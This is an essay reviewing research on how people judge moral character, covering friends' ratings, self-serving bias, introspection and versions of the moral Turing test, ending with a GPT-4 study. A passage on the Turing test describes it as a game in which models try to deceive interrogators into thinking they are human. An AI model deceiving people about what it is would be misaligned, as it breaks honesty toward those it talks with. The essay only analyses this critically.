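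Informants agreed much more about the overall moral character of the Winston-Salem residents (0.36) than about that of the students (0.08), a difference the averages don't show. Helzer and colleagues suggest that young people's characters may be less settled, or that parents and friends from home may have described an earlier version of the student than college friends did. The students' informants also rated most of them highly, which left less variation to agree about.

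People who live close together can still disagree about each other's character. Smith and Apicella, in *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers Disagree on Perceptions of Moral Character*, asked 94 Hadza people to rank the others in their camps. The judges agreed fairly well about who worked hard and who hunted well, and they shared a view of how much generosity and hard work contribute to good character. But they disagreed about which campmates had good character, were generous or were honest.

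Self-ratings and informants' ratings correlate more highly on a person's relative strengths and weaknesses than on how that person compares with others. In the Winston-Salem study, the pattern of someone's self-ratings across fairness, honesty, compassion and temperance correlated with an informant's pattern at 0.73. Much of that agreement comes from what most people have in common. Nearly everybody scored lower on temperance than on compassion, so an informant who described the average person would have matched the self-ratings quite well. After Helzer and colleagues subtracted the average pattern, the correlation was 0.32.

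Cohen, Panter and colleagues (2013), in *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, surveyed pairs of people who knew each other well about guilt proneness and honesty-humility, a trait that combines sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Participants tended to assume that their partner's character resembled their own. Two honest friends who each assume this will agree about each other without having noticed anything about the other's character. Substantial agreement remained after the researchers controlled for both real and assumed similarity.

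Besides measuring agreement, they compared the ratings with people's conduct. Low scores, whether from people's own ratings or their partners', went with more delinquency, unethical decisions and misconduct at work. Some of this information was self-reported, but Kim notes that co-workers also reported on the misconduct. A friend's low opinion of someone's honesty was therefore of some use, at least for predicting what colleagues would later say about that person.

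### Why agreement is not accuracy

Helzer and colleagues argue that when judges with separate biases reach similar opinions of a person, something in that person probably explains the agreement. The inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on what else the judges have in common. Suppose that two friends who are equally good judges rate a group of people, and that their ratings correlate at 0.24. The same correlation is compatible with different levels of accuracy. If it comes entirely from the truth about each person, each friend's ratings correlate with the truth at √0.24, or about 0.49. If half of it comes from gossip unrelated to the truth, the figure falls to √0.12, or about 0.35. If all of it comes from such gossip, the figure is zero.

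Averaging the opinions of many friends cancels the mistakes that each friend makes separately but leaves the ones they all make. Twenty colleagues who have only seen the suspicious clerk return money in front of a camera will all call the clerk honest, and the customer would learn little more from all twenty than from one. Correlations also don't reveal any error that is the same for everybody. If every informant rated every friend one point too high, their agreement would not change.

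The Winston-Salem researchers tried to rule out some of these explanations. Agreement stayed about the same when they controlled for how much informants liked the person. They also argue that if informants were repeating what people had told them about themselves, agreement would have been highest on the most flattering traits, but it was lower on those. They cite studies in which the shape of men's faces predicted aggression or cheating as evidence against the idea that everyone relies on the same misleading cues. That is weak support, because people who know a man well don't judge him by the shape of his face. None of these checks rules out a shared reputation, which can spread even among people who don't especially like the person.

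Disagreement can mislead too. A man may act differently in different company, as Doris would have predicted, and be patient at work but short-tempered at home. His secretary and his son would then rate him differently, even though each accurately described what they had seen.

Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, used two samples with 458 participants in total to divide impressions of a person into three parts: shared moral character, on which the person and the informants agree; moral identity, which only the person sees; and moral reputation, which only the informants see. They also removed the effects of the tendency to describe people favourably and the tendency to agree with any statement. According to a news report on the study, *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024), shared moral character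 explained less than a fifth of the overall impressions, moral identity about a quarter, and moral reputation much less. The tendency to describe people favourably explained a good deal.

The shared part was small, but it was the most clearly connected with conduct. In the second sample, 192 people each brought somebody who knew them well to the laboratory and played a game in which they decided how much money to put into a common fund. Those with higher shared moral character gave more. People with a higher moral identity attached more importance to various moral values, but this concerns their opinions, not their conduct. The game result suggests that when a person and a friend agree about the person's character, they are partly right, though a single game is a narrow test. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) point out in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness*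 that people may keep money in similar tasks because they need it. In one study they cite, 47% of online workers gave financial need as their main reason for keeping a bonus they could have donated.

### Friends' reports against recordings

Bollich (2016), in *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors*, compared self-reports and peer reports of moral behaviour with what people did in daily life. At Washington University in St. Louis, 216 undergraduates reported on their own everyday moral behaviour, such as expressing gratitude or sympathy. Up to five peers of each student, 982 in all, answered in confidence about the same behaviours. The students then wore an audio recorder for several days, and trained assistants coded the clips.

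The students and their peers agreed with one another moderately well, but neither group's reports matched the recordings well, and Bollich concluded that neither could count as accurate by that standard. This is a problem for anyone who treats agreement as a sign of truth, and for the idea that long acquaintance lets an observer read somebody's conduct. Robison's observer, who could tell from Paul's face that he felt guilty, relied on years of earlier judgements about Paul, but these students' friends seem to have been poor judges of something much easier to observe than guilt.

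However, a few days of short clips may not be a fair test of the friends' judgements. In the earlier recordings, people expressed gratitude in only 3.2% of their clips, and 16 of the 186 participants never did. At that rate, a person with around 100 usable clips would express thanks in three or four of them, and one dinner party could double that number.

As with the schoolchildren, if two weekends' recordings correlate at r, even somebody who knew exactly how often each person does something over the long run could match one weekend's recording at only √r. For gratitude in the meditation trial, that ceiling is √0.05, or about 0.22, so a friend with perfect knowledge would have looked like a bad judge. For complaining, it is √0.78, or about 0.88, so sampling could not explain a friend's poor judgement. The undergraduates were a different group on a different schedule, and 0.05 is an uncertain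 estimate, but the contrast is large enough to show that the recordings test friends' judgements of some behaviours much more fairly than others.

The assistants who coded the clips were also more reliable on some behaviours than on others. In the earlier study they agreed almost perfectly about apologies and affection but very poorly about pessimism, where their reliability was 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the categories are doubtful measures of morality. Pessimism counted as a negative moral behaviour, but one of the examples given is "I doubt this medication will help," which may simply be realistic when a patient with cancer says it.

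A recorder picks up only what people say aloud, so it misses acts such as giving someone a lift to the airport, sending a cruel text message or faking an expense claim. The assistants often could not tell what a conversation was about from less than a minute of sound. Bollich and colleagues say that the method cannot capture cheating or dishonesty and does not allow confident conclusions about motives. Wearing a recorder might also change how people behave, though earlier research cited in *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* (2017) found that participants did not think it very obtrusive.

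The peers' reports can also be wrong. David Funder's model of how people judge personality, which Kim describes, has four steps: the person does something relevant to the trait, and the judge is able to observe it, notices it, and interprets it correctly. A peer's judgement of a student can go wrong at any of these steps. Her peers may share a class with her but never see her with her grandmother, or be so used to her thanking people that they no longer notice. Even a friend who notices everything has to decide what counts as "often", and people decide that by comparing with those around them. Sun and Schwitzgebel give the example of Mexicans, who rate themselves as less sociable than Americans do, although recordings of daily life show the opposite. The peers may also have rated people they liked too generously.

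Both sources were probably at fault, in proportions that vary with the behaviour. The peers in Bollich's study reported on the same acts that the assistants coded, so their reports can't be defended as descriptions of underlying character. When friends say that somebody is always sympathetic, the recordings are a good reason to doubt that they have kept track of how often she is. But the recordings are no reason to doubt a friend who says that this person would never steal, because no recording in the study could have shown whether she would. The results of Cohen and colleagues are more relevant to that kind of question, and they support the friend's judgement.

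A similar comparison suggests that ordinary personality traits are also hard to judge. Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, recorded 87 people over two days and compared the recordings with ratings of five broad traits, such as extraversion, by the people themselves, informants and strangers. The associations were again modest.

### What strangers can tell

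Strangers lack even the friend's partial record, and the wrong cue easily misleads them. For example, the investors who trusted a partner for refusing to sacrifice somebody in a trolley problem got back no more of their money. Kim looked for a better cue in people's spontaneous written answers to interview questions designed to bring out their moral character. Groups of judges who had never met the writers read the answers and rated the writers, and the groups' ratings predicted the writers' unethical behaviour.

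The judges' ratings predicted misconduct better when they assessed a specific trait, such as a writer's guilt proneness or conscientiousness, than when they assessed moral character as a whole. Their ratings of honesty-humility were less predictive, partly because the judges tended to see greed as a sign of ambition and hard work. The harder the writers tried to make a good impression, the more the judges' ratings outperformed the writers' self-ratings. When the writers were trying hardest, only the judges' ratings still predicted the writers' behaviour.

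Kim explains this by saying that people's answers reveal things they do not know about themselves and so cannot hide. That may be true, but the suspicious clerk would find it easier to hide from a single customer than from a panel of readers. Unlike a customer who exchanges two sentences with a clerk, Kim's judges worked in groups, so some of their separate mistakes could cancel out, and they read replies to questions written for the purpose.

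## How judging oneself differs from judging another

The judges in Kim's research sometimes predicted a writer's misconduct better than the writer's self-ratings did, though they had read only a few answers. This is surprising, because a subject normally knows things that no observer saw. A clerk who keeps the second ten-pound note may remember noticing it and what came to mind next. But the clerk also has the most to lose from a harsh verdict. Psychologists have studied the effects of this knowledge and self-interest by comparing how people explain and judge their own acts with how others explain and judge similar ones.

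### The situation or the person

In 1971 Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett claimed that people tend to explain their own actions by what the situation required, while observers explain the same actions by the person's lasting traits. A clerk who stole would say "I was short of money that week", while a customer would say "That clerk is a thief." Jones and Nisbett thought this happens because the two attend to different things and because subjects know more about their own circumstances.

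Psychologists call this the actor–observer asymmetry, and for decades textbooks presented it as firmly established. In 2006 Malle pooled 173 studies from 113 articles and found almost no sign of it. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) reports that the average effect size, d, lay between −0.015 and 0.095, depending on the statistical method. d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the average to zero.

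A difference remained under some conditions. For negative events, subjects blamed the situation more and observers blamed the person more, as Jones and Nisbett had predicted. For positive events, the pattern reversed. This looks more like self-flattery than a general difference in point of view, and it is a problem for moral judgement because keeping somebody else's money is a negative event. The predicted difference also appeared when the events were hypothetical or the researchers portrayed the subject as highly unusual. In 20 studies that let people explain behaviour in their own words, the effect size was 0.32. It was 0.42 in the ten whose observers knew the subject well, although Jones and Nisbett had expected closeness to reduce the difference.

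### Reasons and background causes

Malle, Joshua Knobe and Sarah Nelson argued that the contrast between person and situation was the wrong one to study. Suppose a woman yelled at a boy. The explanations "because he broke the window" and "because it was so hot outside" both mention the situation, so the older theory treats them alike. But the broken window was her reason for yelling, whereas the heat may have shortened her temper without her thinking about it.

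On their account, an agent's reasons are the beliefs and desires in light of which the agent decided to act. Background causes, which they call the causal history of reasons, help explain why the agent had those reasons. They give the example of Brian, who used heavy drugs at a party. His reasons were that he was curious about what it would feel like and thought it would be cool. He also grew up in a home where people dealt drugs, and others at the party were using them. These facts may help explain his choice even if he never considered them.

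Malle and colleagues predicted that subjects would give relatively more reasons and observers relatively more background causes. In one of their studies, 221 students explained either their own behaviour or someone else's, including good deeds, such as helping a friend, and minor wrongs, such as lying or insulting somebody behind their back. For intentional behaviour, students explaining themselves gave an average of 1.27 reasons and 0.23 background causes, while those explaining others gave 0.99 and 0.42. Across nine studies with more than 1,300 participants, the difference had an effect size of 0.69. The participants were all from North America, and people elsewhere may explain themselves differently.

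Observers in that study still gave more reasons than background causes, and in the main set of studies only 5% of all explanations mentioned a stable trait. So people explain acts by character less readily than Jones and Nisbett supposed. But a customer who explains the theft by calling the clerk dishonest does not address what the clerk was thinking.

Neither kind of explanation always makes the subject look better. Giving reasons makes a person look rational and in control, which helps if the reasons are good. But a clerk whose reason was "I wanted the ten pounds" might do better to mention growing up among people who kept whatever they found.

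Observers may give fewer reasons because they don't know them or because they don't try to find them. To test the effect of knowledge, Malle and colleagues had students describe a conflict with a partner, friend or parent and explain what the other person had done. Strangers then listened to the recordings and explained the same behaviour. Reasons made up no larger a share of the students' explanations than of the strangers'. But when the students gave reasons, they said more than the strangers about what the other person had believed and less about what the person had wanted. This could matter a good deal in a moral case, because many excuses depend on what the subject believed.

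Effort made more difference in another experiment. Strangers who simply explained the behaviour in somebody's story gave an average of 1.04 reasons, while those told to make the storyteller look good gave 1.81, about as many as the storytellers themselves. The experiment had only 29 pairs of participants, and it counted the reasons without checking whether they were true, so a charitable customer who thinks of several reasons for the clerk's behaviour could still be wrong about all of them.

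Subjects and observers also phrase beliefs differently. Someone who turns on a sprinkler usually says "because the plants were dry", while an observer is more likely to say "because she thought the plants were dry". Similarly, the clerk might say "I kept it because the customer had already gone." A manager who heard this might not think to ask whether the customer had really gone, or whether the clerk had looked.

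### Leniency towards oneself

People may also apply a lower standard to themselves. In *Being good to look good* (2022), Dong, Kupfer and colleagues asked 201 Americans to divide $10 with a stranger, with a small chance that their choice would be paid out. They could keep either $8 or $5 and give away the rest. Afterwards they rated how acceptable their choice was, from −3 to 3. Another 100 people, who had no stake in the division, rated both choices.

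Sixty-nine of the 201 kept $8, and they rated that choice as more acceptable than the observers did. Ratings of the even split did not differl significantly between the two roles. The gap over keeping $8 could reflect a double standard, but it could also reflect who chose to keep $8, since people who see nothing wrong with an uneven split are presumably more likely to choose one.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one person in three rates keeping $8 at 2, whoever does it, that everyone else rates it at −1, and that people act on their opinions. Those who keep $8 will all rate their choice at 2, while the observers' average will be (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0. The gap is two points, even though everyone judges themselves and others by the same standard.

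In another experiment, Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 198 people in the Netherlands, mostly students, to imagine either themselves or a co-worker doing four questionable things at work, such as telling a friend about a confidential project. Among participants who tended to adjust their behaviour to win approval, those who described themselves as more sensitive to injustice blamed the co-worker more, but did not blame themselves more. Among participants who cared less about approval, the more sensitive people blamed themselves more, but did not clearly differ in how much they blamed the co-worker.

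Some people judge others more strictly than themselves, and some seem to do the opposite. One weakness of the experiment is that imagining a breach of confidence may not prompt the excuses people think of after a real one.

The results of the money study were similar. Participants who said that being moral was central to their identity judged other people's selfish choices more harshly but were no harder on their own, and the contrast was greater among those who cared about status. They were also somewhat more likely to split the money evenly, so it would be unfair to call them all hypocrites. But a customer who hears the clerk denounce thieves learns little about how the clerk would judge his or her own theft.

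Leniency towards oneself is sometimes justified, because the subject may know of a real excuse. A clerk who kept a banknote to cover a shortage in the till knows about the shortage, and a customer who learned of it might also judge the clerk less harshly. To show that the clerk is biased, one would have to show that the clerk would reject the same excuse from a colleague.

### When the attributor benefits or likes the subject

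Self-interest can also distort how people judge others. Suppose the clerk deliberately undercharges a customer. The customer has watched the clerk cheat an employer, but may well think the clerk is a decent person.

Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, staged an unfair decision of this kind. Nearly 700 Americans typed tongue twisters and were then told that their error rate was 23.4%, against 12.1% for another participant. A third person, the "decider", supposedly chose how much of a £1 bonus each typist would lose. In the fair version, the participant lost 75 pence and the more accurate typist lost 25. The unfair version reversed these penalties, so the participant gained from the injustice. Both the decider and the other typist were fictitious.

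Participants tended to judge the decider's character more favourably when they themselves had benefited from the unfair decision. The bias disappeared among those who had first read a short lesson about it. However, the lesson included instructions to judge by norms such as fairness rather than self-interest, followed by a comprehension test, so some participants may have given the answer they had just learned without changing their private opinion of the decider. In a later experiment, Lu and colleagues found no evidence that combining the lesson with a demand for justification reduced the bias. Asking people to justify their judgements did not reduce it in three other experiments either, perhaps because they faced no real scrutiny or consequences.

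Liking can have a similar effect even when the attributor gains nothing. Bocian, Myslinska Szarek and colleagues (2022), in *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments*, told 653 people in Poland that they were having a live video chat, but showed them a recording of an actress. Participants made facial expressions of various emotions, and the actress either copied them or kept her face still. Participants then read a supervisor's report on her and rated how trustworthy, fair, just, considerate and reliable she was on a seven-point scale.

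| What the supervisor's report said | She copied their expressions | She kept her face still | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always admits to being late | 5.77 | 5.18 | 0.59 |
| Nothing about her honesty | 5.04 | 3.98 | 1.06 |
| She altered a job sheet to hide being late | 3.59 | 2.53 | 1.06 |

Bocian and colleagues conclude that information about past conduct limits the effect of liking but doesn't remove it. The averages support this more clearly for good conduct than for bad. Learning that an employee had falsified a record lowered everyone's opinion of her, but it left the gap between those who had warmed to her and those who hadn't at 1.06 points. The effect of liking looks smaller in standardised units partly because ratings of the dishonest employee varied more.

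Her reported conduct still affected ratings more than her charm did, with average ratings differing by 2.42 points between the good and bad reports and by 0.91 points depending on whether she copied people's expressions. In a further experiment, moral information changed an impression based on liking about three times as much as liking changed an impression based on moral information.

Some of the effect may have been reasonable, since a woman who stares blankly at somebody pulling faces does seem less considerate than one who joins in, and consideration was one of the five traits. But copying a smile is very poor evidence that a person fills in job sheets honestly. The team also found the bias when they got participants to like the other person by telling them that the two shared personal preferences, which has even less to do with morality.

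These biases probably affect self-judgement too, because the clerk has at least as much interest in the verdict as anyone else, and most people like themselves more than they like a stranger on a screen.

### Whether people know why they acted

A clerk who overcame these biases might still not know the answer. Kant thought that people could never rule out a hidden motive of self-love. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, raised a broader doubt, arguing that people often cannot tell what influenced them even when the true explanation would not embarrass them. (This is the same Nisbett who proposed the actor–observer asymmetry.)

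In one experiment, participants took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill that the experimenter said would cause palpitations and trembling. The researchers expected them to blame the pill for these symptoms of fear and so put up with more. Those given the pill tolerated four times as much current as the others. But when the experimenter asked why, a typical participant said he used to build radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only three of the 12 participants interviewed said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill.

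In an older experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically saw within 45 seconds that they could tie a weight to a cord and use it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord. This didn't help anyone solve the problem, but everyone who saw it credited it instead of the swinging cord.

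*Stranger than Fiction*, an article about everyday confabulation, describes Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, a consumer survey in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. People confabulate when they answer a question about their reasons without knowing the answer and without intending to deceive, so they can sincerely give a false account of their motives.

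A study by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, is closer to moral judgement. High-school students gave their opinions on using buses to integrate schools racially. A week or two later they joined a group discussion in which a student working for the experimenters argued against their view. Most of those who had supported busing turned against it. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the former supporters remembered opposing busing all along.

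This result casts doubt on using a wrongdoer's memory to establish what he believed at the time. Rosen doubted that he could tell whether a man had lied while knowing it was wrong or had briefly persuaded himself that it was justified. If a single conversation can make people forget what they used to think about school integration, even the liar's honest recollection may not show which of these happened.

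Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people explain their own behaviour by looking for a plausible cause, and are right when it happens to be the real one. If so, a clerk who says "I must have been worried about the rent" may be reasoning in much the same way as a customer who knows the rent is due and is trying to explain the clerk's behaviour.

### What the critics saved

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics about introspection have confused a mental process with its causes. Shoppers may have preferred one pair of stockings because of its position, but the position was not part of their deliberation, so failing to report it does not show that they were wrong about how they deliberated. Shoppers who remember comparing how the stockings felt may be remembering correctly.

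The distinction is useful in moral cases, where people often want to know what a person was considering. The participants who took the shocks could say that they were thinking about the shock. The clerk may likewise know that he or she noticed the second note and thought of the rent. But the objection does not make the shopper's explanation correct. If the stockings were identical, the shopper cannot have preferred one pair because its weave was finer, even if the shopper sincerely believed it was.

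Newer evidence also suggests that people know more about their choices than Nisbett and Wilson allowed. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people how much weight they had given to each feature of the options they chose between, then compared the answers with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly described their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as would be expected from guessing. Decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their weights.

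In these controlled settings, the relevant features were in plain view. The earlier experiments involved influences that people had little reason to suspect, such as a dummy pill or a position on a table, so the two sets of results are compatible. A clerk may know how much the money mattered compared with the risk of getting caught, but not that an irritating song on the radio made the customer's loss seem less important. Morris and colleagues also have not shown that people would be as accurate about a motive they were ashamed of.

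### What each role can see

In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed that whether people know themselves better than others do depends on the trait. People should be better judges of their own traits when these are hard to observe, such as anxiety. Others should be better judges of traits that people very much want to have, such as intelligence, because the wish distorts how people see themselves. Vazire checked 165 people's self-ratings, and ratings of them by friends and strangers, against behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety-related traits, and their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. All three groups did about equally well on traits such as talkativeness, which are easy to see and carry less prestige.

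Vazire's two principles conflict for honesty, because it is hard to observe, which favours self-judgement, and nearly everyone wants to have it, which favours judgement by others. The clerk knows about thefts that nobody saw but has a strong motive to think of them as exceptions. A colleague has less reason to excuse the thefts but may never have seen one. The colleague should be the better judge of whether the clerk talks down to customers, because that is unflattering and easy to hear. Vazire did not test moral traits like these, but the idea fits the finding that friends and relatives agree very little about a person's honesty.

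The clerk is usually the best authority on whether he or she noticed the second note on a particular occasion. Much of the blame depends on this, and the experiments on introspection give little reason to doubt a truthful answer given promptly, though they do for one given months later. A colleague who has watched the clerk on busy and quiet days can better judge what tends to influence the clerk's behaviour. The clerk could notice the same pattern, but people rarely track their own behaviour this way.

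Neither the clerk nor an observer can know what the clerk would have done that afternoon if the shop had been full. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people who had failed to help somebody in distress persistently denied that the presence of other bystanders had influenced them. The researchers could detect this influence only because they had compared people who were alone with people who were in company. A bystander could only have guessed what he or she would have done alone.

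## The moral Turing test and what its interrogator can see

So far, the attributor and the subject have both been people. In a moral Turing test, a human interrogator judges two hidden participants, one of them a machine, from text alone. Even the customer in the shop had more evidence, because the customer could watch the clerk glance up at the camera.

Alan Turing proposed the original game in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to be worth discussing. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, each of which tries to pass for the human, and must say which is which. Turing kept both out of sight so that the machine would not lose because it lacked a face or a voice. The interrogator could ask about anything, and Turing's examples included a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. The machine passes if interrogators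 cannot reliably pick out the human. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

### Three designs

In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser asked how anyone could tell that a machine had become a moral agent. Philosophers who disagree about what makes an act right will also disagree about what to demand of the machine. Turing's imitation game seemed to offer a way to avoid this problem, because a Kantian and a utilitarian can agree on whether they can tell the machine from a person. Allen and colleagues described three versions of the test.

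| Test | What the interrogator sees | What stays hidden | What the interrogator must say | When the machine passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational | Typed answers to questions about morality | Which participant is the machine, and how either behaves elsewhere | Which participant is the machine | Interrogators do no better than chance |
| Action | Pairs of descriptions of morally significant things that a human and a machine actually did | Which agent did which, and any detail that would give this away | Which agent is the machine | Interrogators do no better than chance |
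| Comparative | The same pairs of descriptions | The same | Whether one agent is less moral than the other | Interrogators do not pick the machine as the less moral one more often than the human |

Allen and colleagues had doubts about all three. They thought the conversational test relied heavily on the ability to explain a moral judgement. A Kantian might accept this, since Kant held that a good agent must reason in a certain way. But a utilitarian cares more about what the agent does, and many people regard small children, or even dogs, as moral agents although they cannot explain their actions. The test could also pass a bad agent, which seems at least as worrying, since a talented swindler could talk very well about honesty.

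The action test judges conduct instead of talk, but a machine can fail it for behaving well. For example, a human and a machine might both work at tills, with the machine returning every overpayment and the human returning most of them. An interrogator who spots the difference will identify the machine, which then fails because it was more honest. Allen and colleagues concluded that being indistinguishable from a human was the wrong standard and suggested the comparative test instead.

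They still thought the comparative test might be too easy. A machine could do better than the human in most pairs, do something dreadful in one, and come out ahead overall. The organisers could require that the machine never do worse in any pair, but even then it would only have matched a human. Since people often behave badly, the designers of a machine might reasonably aim higher.

The comparative test also loses the advantage that made Turing's game attractive, because interrogators have to apply their own standards to say which agent is less moral. The clerk's relatives think that a careless customer has given the money away, so they would find nothing wrong with a machine that kept it. The same machine could therefore pass with the relatives as interrogators and fail with the customer.

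In the other two tests, the machine fails if interrogators do better than chance, so the result depends on how many guesses they make. They need 15 right out of 20 to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 52% right if they make 2,860 independent guesses. A machine that fools people almost half the time will probably pass a small test and fail a large one. A fixed pass mark, such as Turing's 70%, would avoid this problem, though he offered that figure only as a forecast.

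### Who is judging whom

Thomas and Hussain object that the conversational test examines the machine in the wrong role. An interrogator might tell the machine that Mr X lies in certain situations and ask whether this is wrong. If the machine says yes, it is the attributor and Mr X is the subject. The interrogator has learned that the machine can apply the word "wrong" to somebody else's lie, but not whether the machine itself lies. Arnold and Scheutz had already argued in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016) that a test of morality should be based on morally significant action. Thomas and Hussain add the distinction between attributing and acting to explain what goes wrong in tests that are not.

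A conversation is conduct as well as an exchange of opinions. If somebody asks whether it would be all right to leave an elderly father alone for a week, and the machine gives whatever answer seems most welcome, it has done something to that person. The machine is also trying to make the interrogator believe that it is human. Cameron Jones, who ran a recent version of the ordinary Turing test, calls it "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The interrogator has agreed to play, so this deception is closer to bluffing at poker than to lying to a friend. Still, it is odd to look for a moral agent by rewarding whichever machine deceives people best, and the conversational test does not require the interrogator to take the deception into account.

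Thomas and Hussain extend their objection to the action test, arguing that describing an action is very different from performing one and that a description cannot guarantee that the agent really acts that way. The objection is much weaker here because Allen and colleagues specified descriptions of things the machine had actually done. The machine is now the subject, and the interrogator is trying to identify it by its own conduct. Similarly, jurors hardly ever see the crime and hear about it from witnesses, but the trial is still about what the defendant did.

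The remaining part of the objection concerns who writes the descriptions. "The machine withheld the diagnosis" and "the machine spared the patient's feelings" could describe the same event, and whoever chose between them has acted as an attributor before the interrogator starts reading. That person also chose which of the machine's acts to include. A company describing its own product would have an interest in both choices. Independent witnesses or complete records would help. The interrogator could not learn from them why the machine acted as it did, but people have the same difficulty when they judge each other.

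### What to hide from the interrogator

In *On the criteria of the imitation for the artificial intelligent systems*, Thomas proposes a criterion for when a machine has successfully imitated a human in a moral situation, instead of designing another test. Thomas approaches it through three questions about the existing one:

1. How does the test arrange the assessment?
2. What is the interrogator's role?
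3. What information should the test conceal from the interrogator?

The distinction between attributor and subject helps clarify who judges whom, and for what, in each version of the moral Turing test. In the conversational test, the machine judges Mr X, while the interrogator only guesses which participant is the machine. In the comparative test, the interrogator judges the machine's morals and is therefore an attributor in the full sense.

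The interrogator therefore needs different skills in different tests. A copy editor who is good at recognising machine prose might do very well in the conversational test without being a good judge of right and wrong. The comparative test requires moral judgement, so a wise magistrate would be a good choice for it, even one who had never used a chatbot and might do very badly in the conversational test.

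All three designs hide the source, which is sensible if interrogators would otherwise mark a machine down simply for being one. Concealment is harder, though, because the facts that reveal the source can also be morally relevant. Suppose two descriptions each say that somebody sat with a dying patient until morning. One was a nurse whose twelve-hour shift had ended the evening before, and the other was a machine that doesn't get tired. Mentioning the shift lets the interrogator identify the nurse, but deleting it hides that the act was much harder for the nurse, and many people would give the nurse more credit for that reason. No way of editing these descriptions hides the source and also keeps everything an attributor might want to know. The difficulty is smaller when the question is only whether an act was right, since sitting with the patient was right whether or not it was tiring.

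Thomas also argues that whether the subject can feel anything does not matter to an attributor making a moral attribution. The argument uses two characters imagined by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis's madman feels pain, but moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it makes him think about mathematics instead of groaning. Lewis's Martian groans and flinches when hurt, as people do, but has a hydraulic system where people have neurons. Someone who only watched the two would probably notice the Martian's pain and miss the madman's. This makes it plausible that attributors judge by conduct, in which case an interrogator would not need to know what, if anything, the machine feels. Feeling may still be relevant to whether a machine deserves praise or blame. Philosophers also dispute what passing the test would prove. Bohn supports the test in *The Moral Turing Test: a defense*,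 and Diane Proudfoot published a response in 2024.

### GPT-4 against the students

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of these ideas. They tested GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), which is a program that learns to produce text by training on a vast quantity of it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and has since replaced it with far more capable systems.

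The researchers first asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, only broke a convention. Trained raters picked the best student answer about each act. GPT-4 answered the same questions in at most 600 characters each, and the researchers kept its first reply to each.

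American adults then read the ten pairs of passages without knowing that a machine had written any of them. They answered ten questions about each pair, including which answer they agreed with more and which writer seemed more virtuous or more trustworthy. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to say which.

Of the 363 people who agreed to take part, 64 did not finish the survey, which left the 299 mentioned in the paper's abstract. Another 13 failed an attention or comprehension check, so the results are based on 286 people.

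Those 286 participants preferred GPT-4's passages on seven of the ten questions. They agreed with them more and thought the writer more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, and a better person. They had no clear preference on compassion, emotion or bias. Individual scores could range from −10, for someone who chose GPT-4 in all ten pairs, to +10, for someone who always chose the student. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for agreement and −1 for virtue. At least half the participants favoured GPT-4 on each of the seven questions, but the typical preference on virtue was slight, equivalent to choosing GPT-4 in five pairs, the student in four and neither in one.

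When participants had to name the source, they were right about 71% of the time on average. Their accuracy ranged from 58% for the answers about setting a fire to 82% for those about trying on a shirt in a shop, and was clearly better than chance for nine of the ten pairs. GPT-4 therefore passed a form of the comparative test but failed a test of imitation with the same ten passages.

This looks like the situation Allen and colleagues had worried about, in which a machine can be recognised because it does too well. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that quality may have been a clue. On a list of differences, participants most often ticked word choice and length, each chosen by about 70%. GPT-4's passages were on average a quarter longer than the students'. Participants had also read all ten pairs before they guessed, and may have realised in retrospect that half of the passages sounded alike.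 Only seven people had suspected a computer before the researchers mentioned one. An interrogator who expects a machine and has ten samples of its prose is much better placed to recognise it than somebody who comes across one paragraph on a website.

Thomas and Hussain's objection applies in full to this study, because GPT-4 was an attributor in every pair. It judged people such as a robber and a man who hit a pizza delivery boy, and participants then judged its virtue from what it had written. Robbery at gunpoint is easy to condemn, so an honest writer and a dishonest one would produce much the same paragraph about it. As evidence of the writer's honesty, that paragraph has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Participants were still willing to say which writer seemed the better person, just as investors trusted partners because of their answers to a trolley problem.

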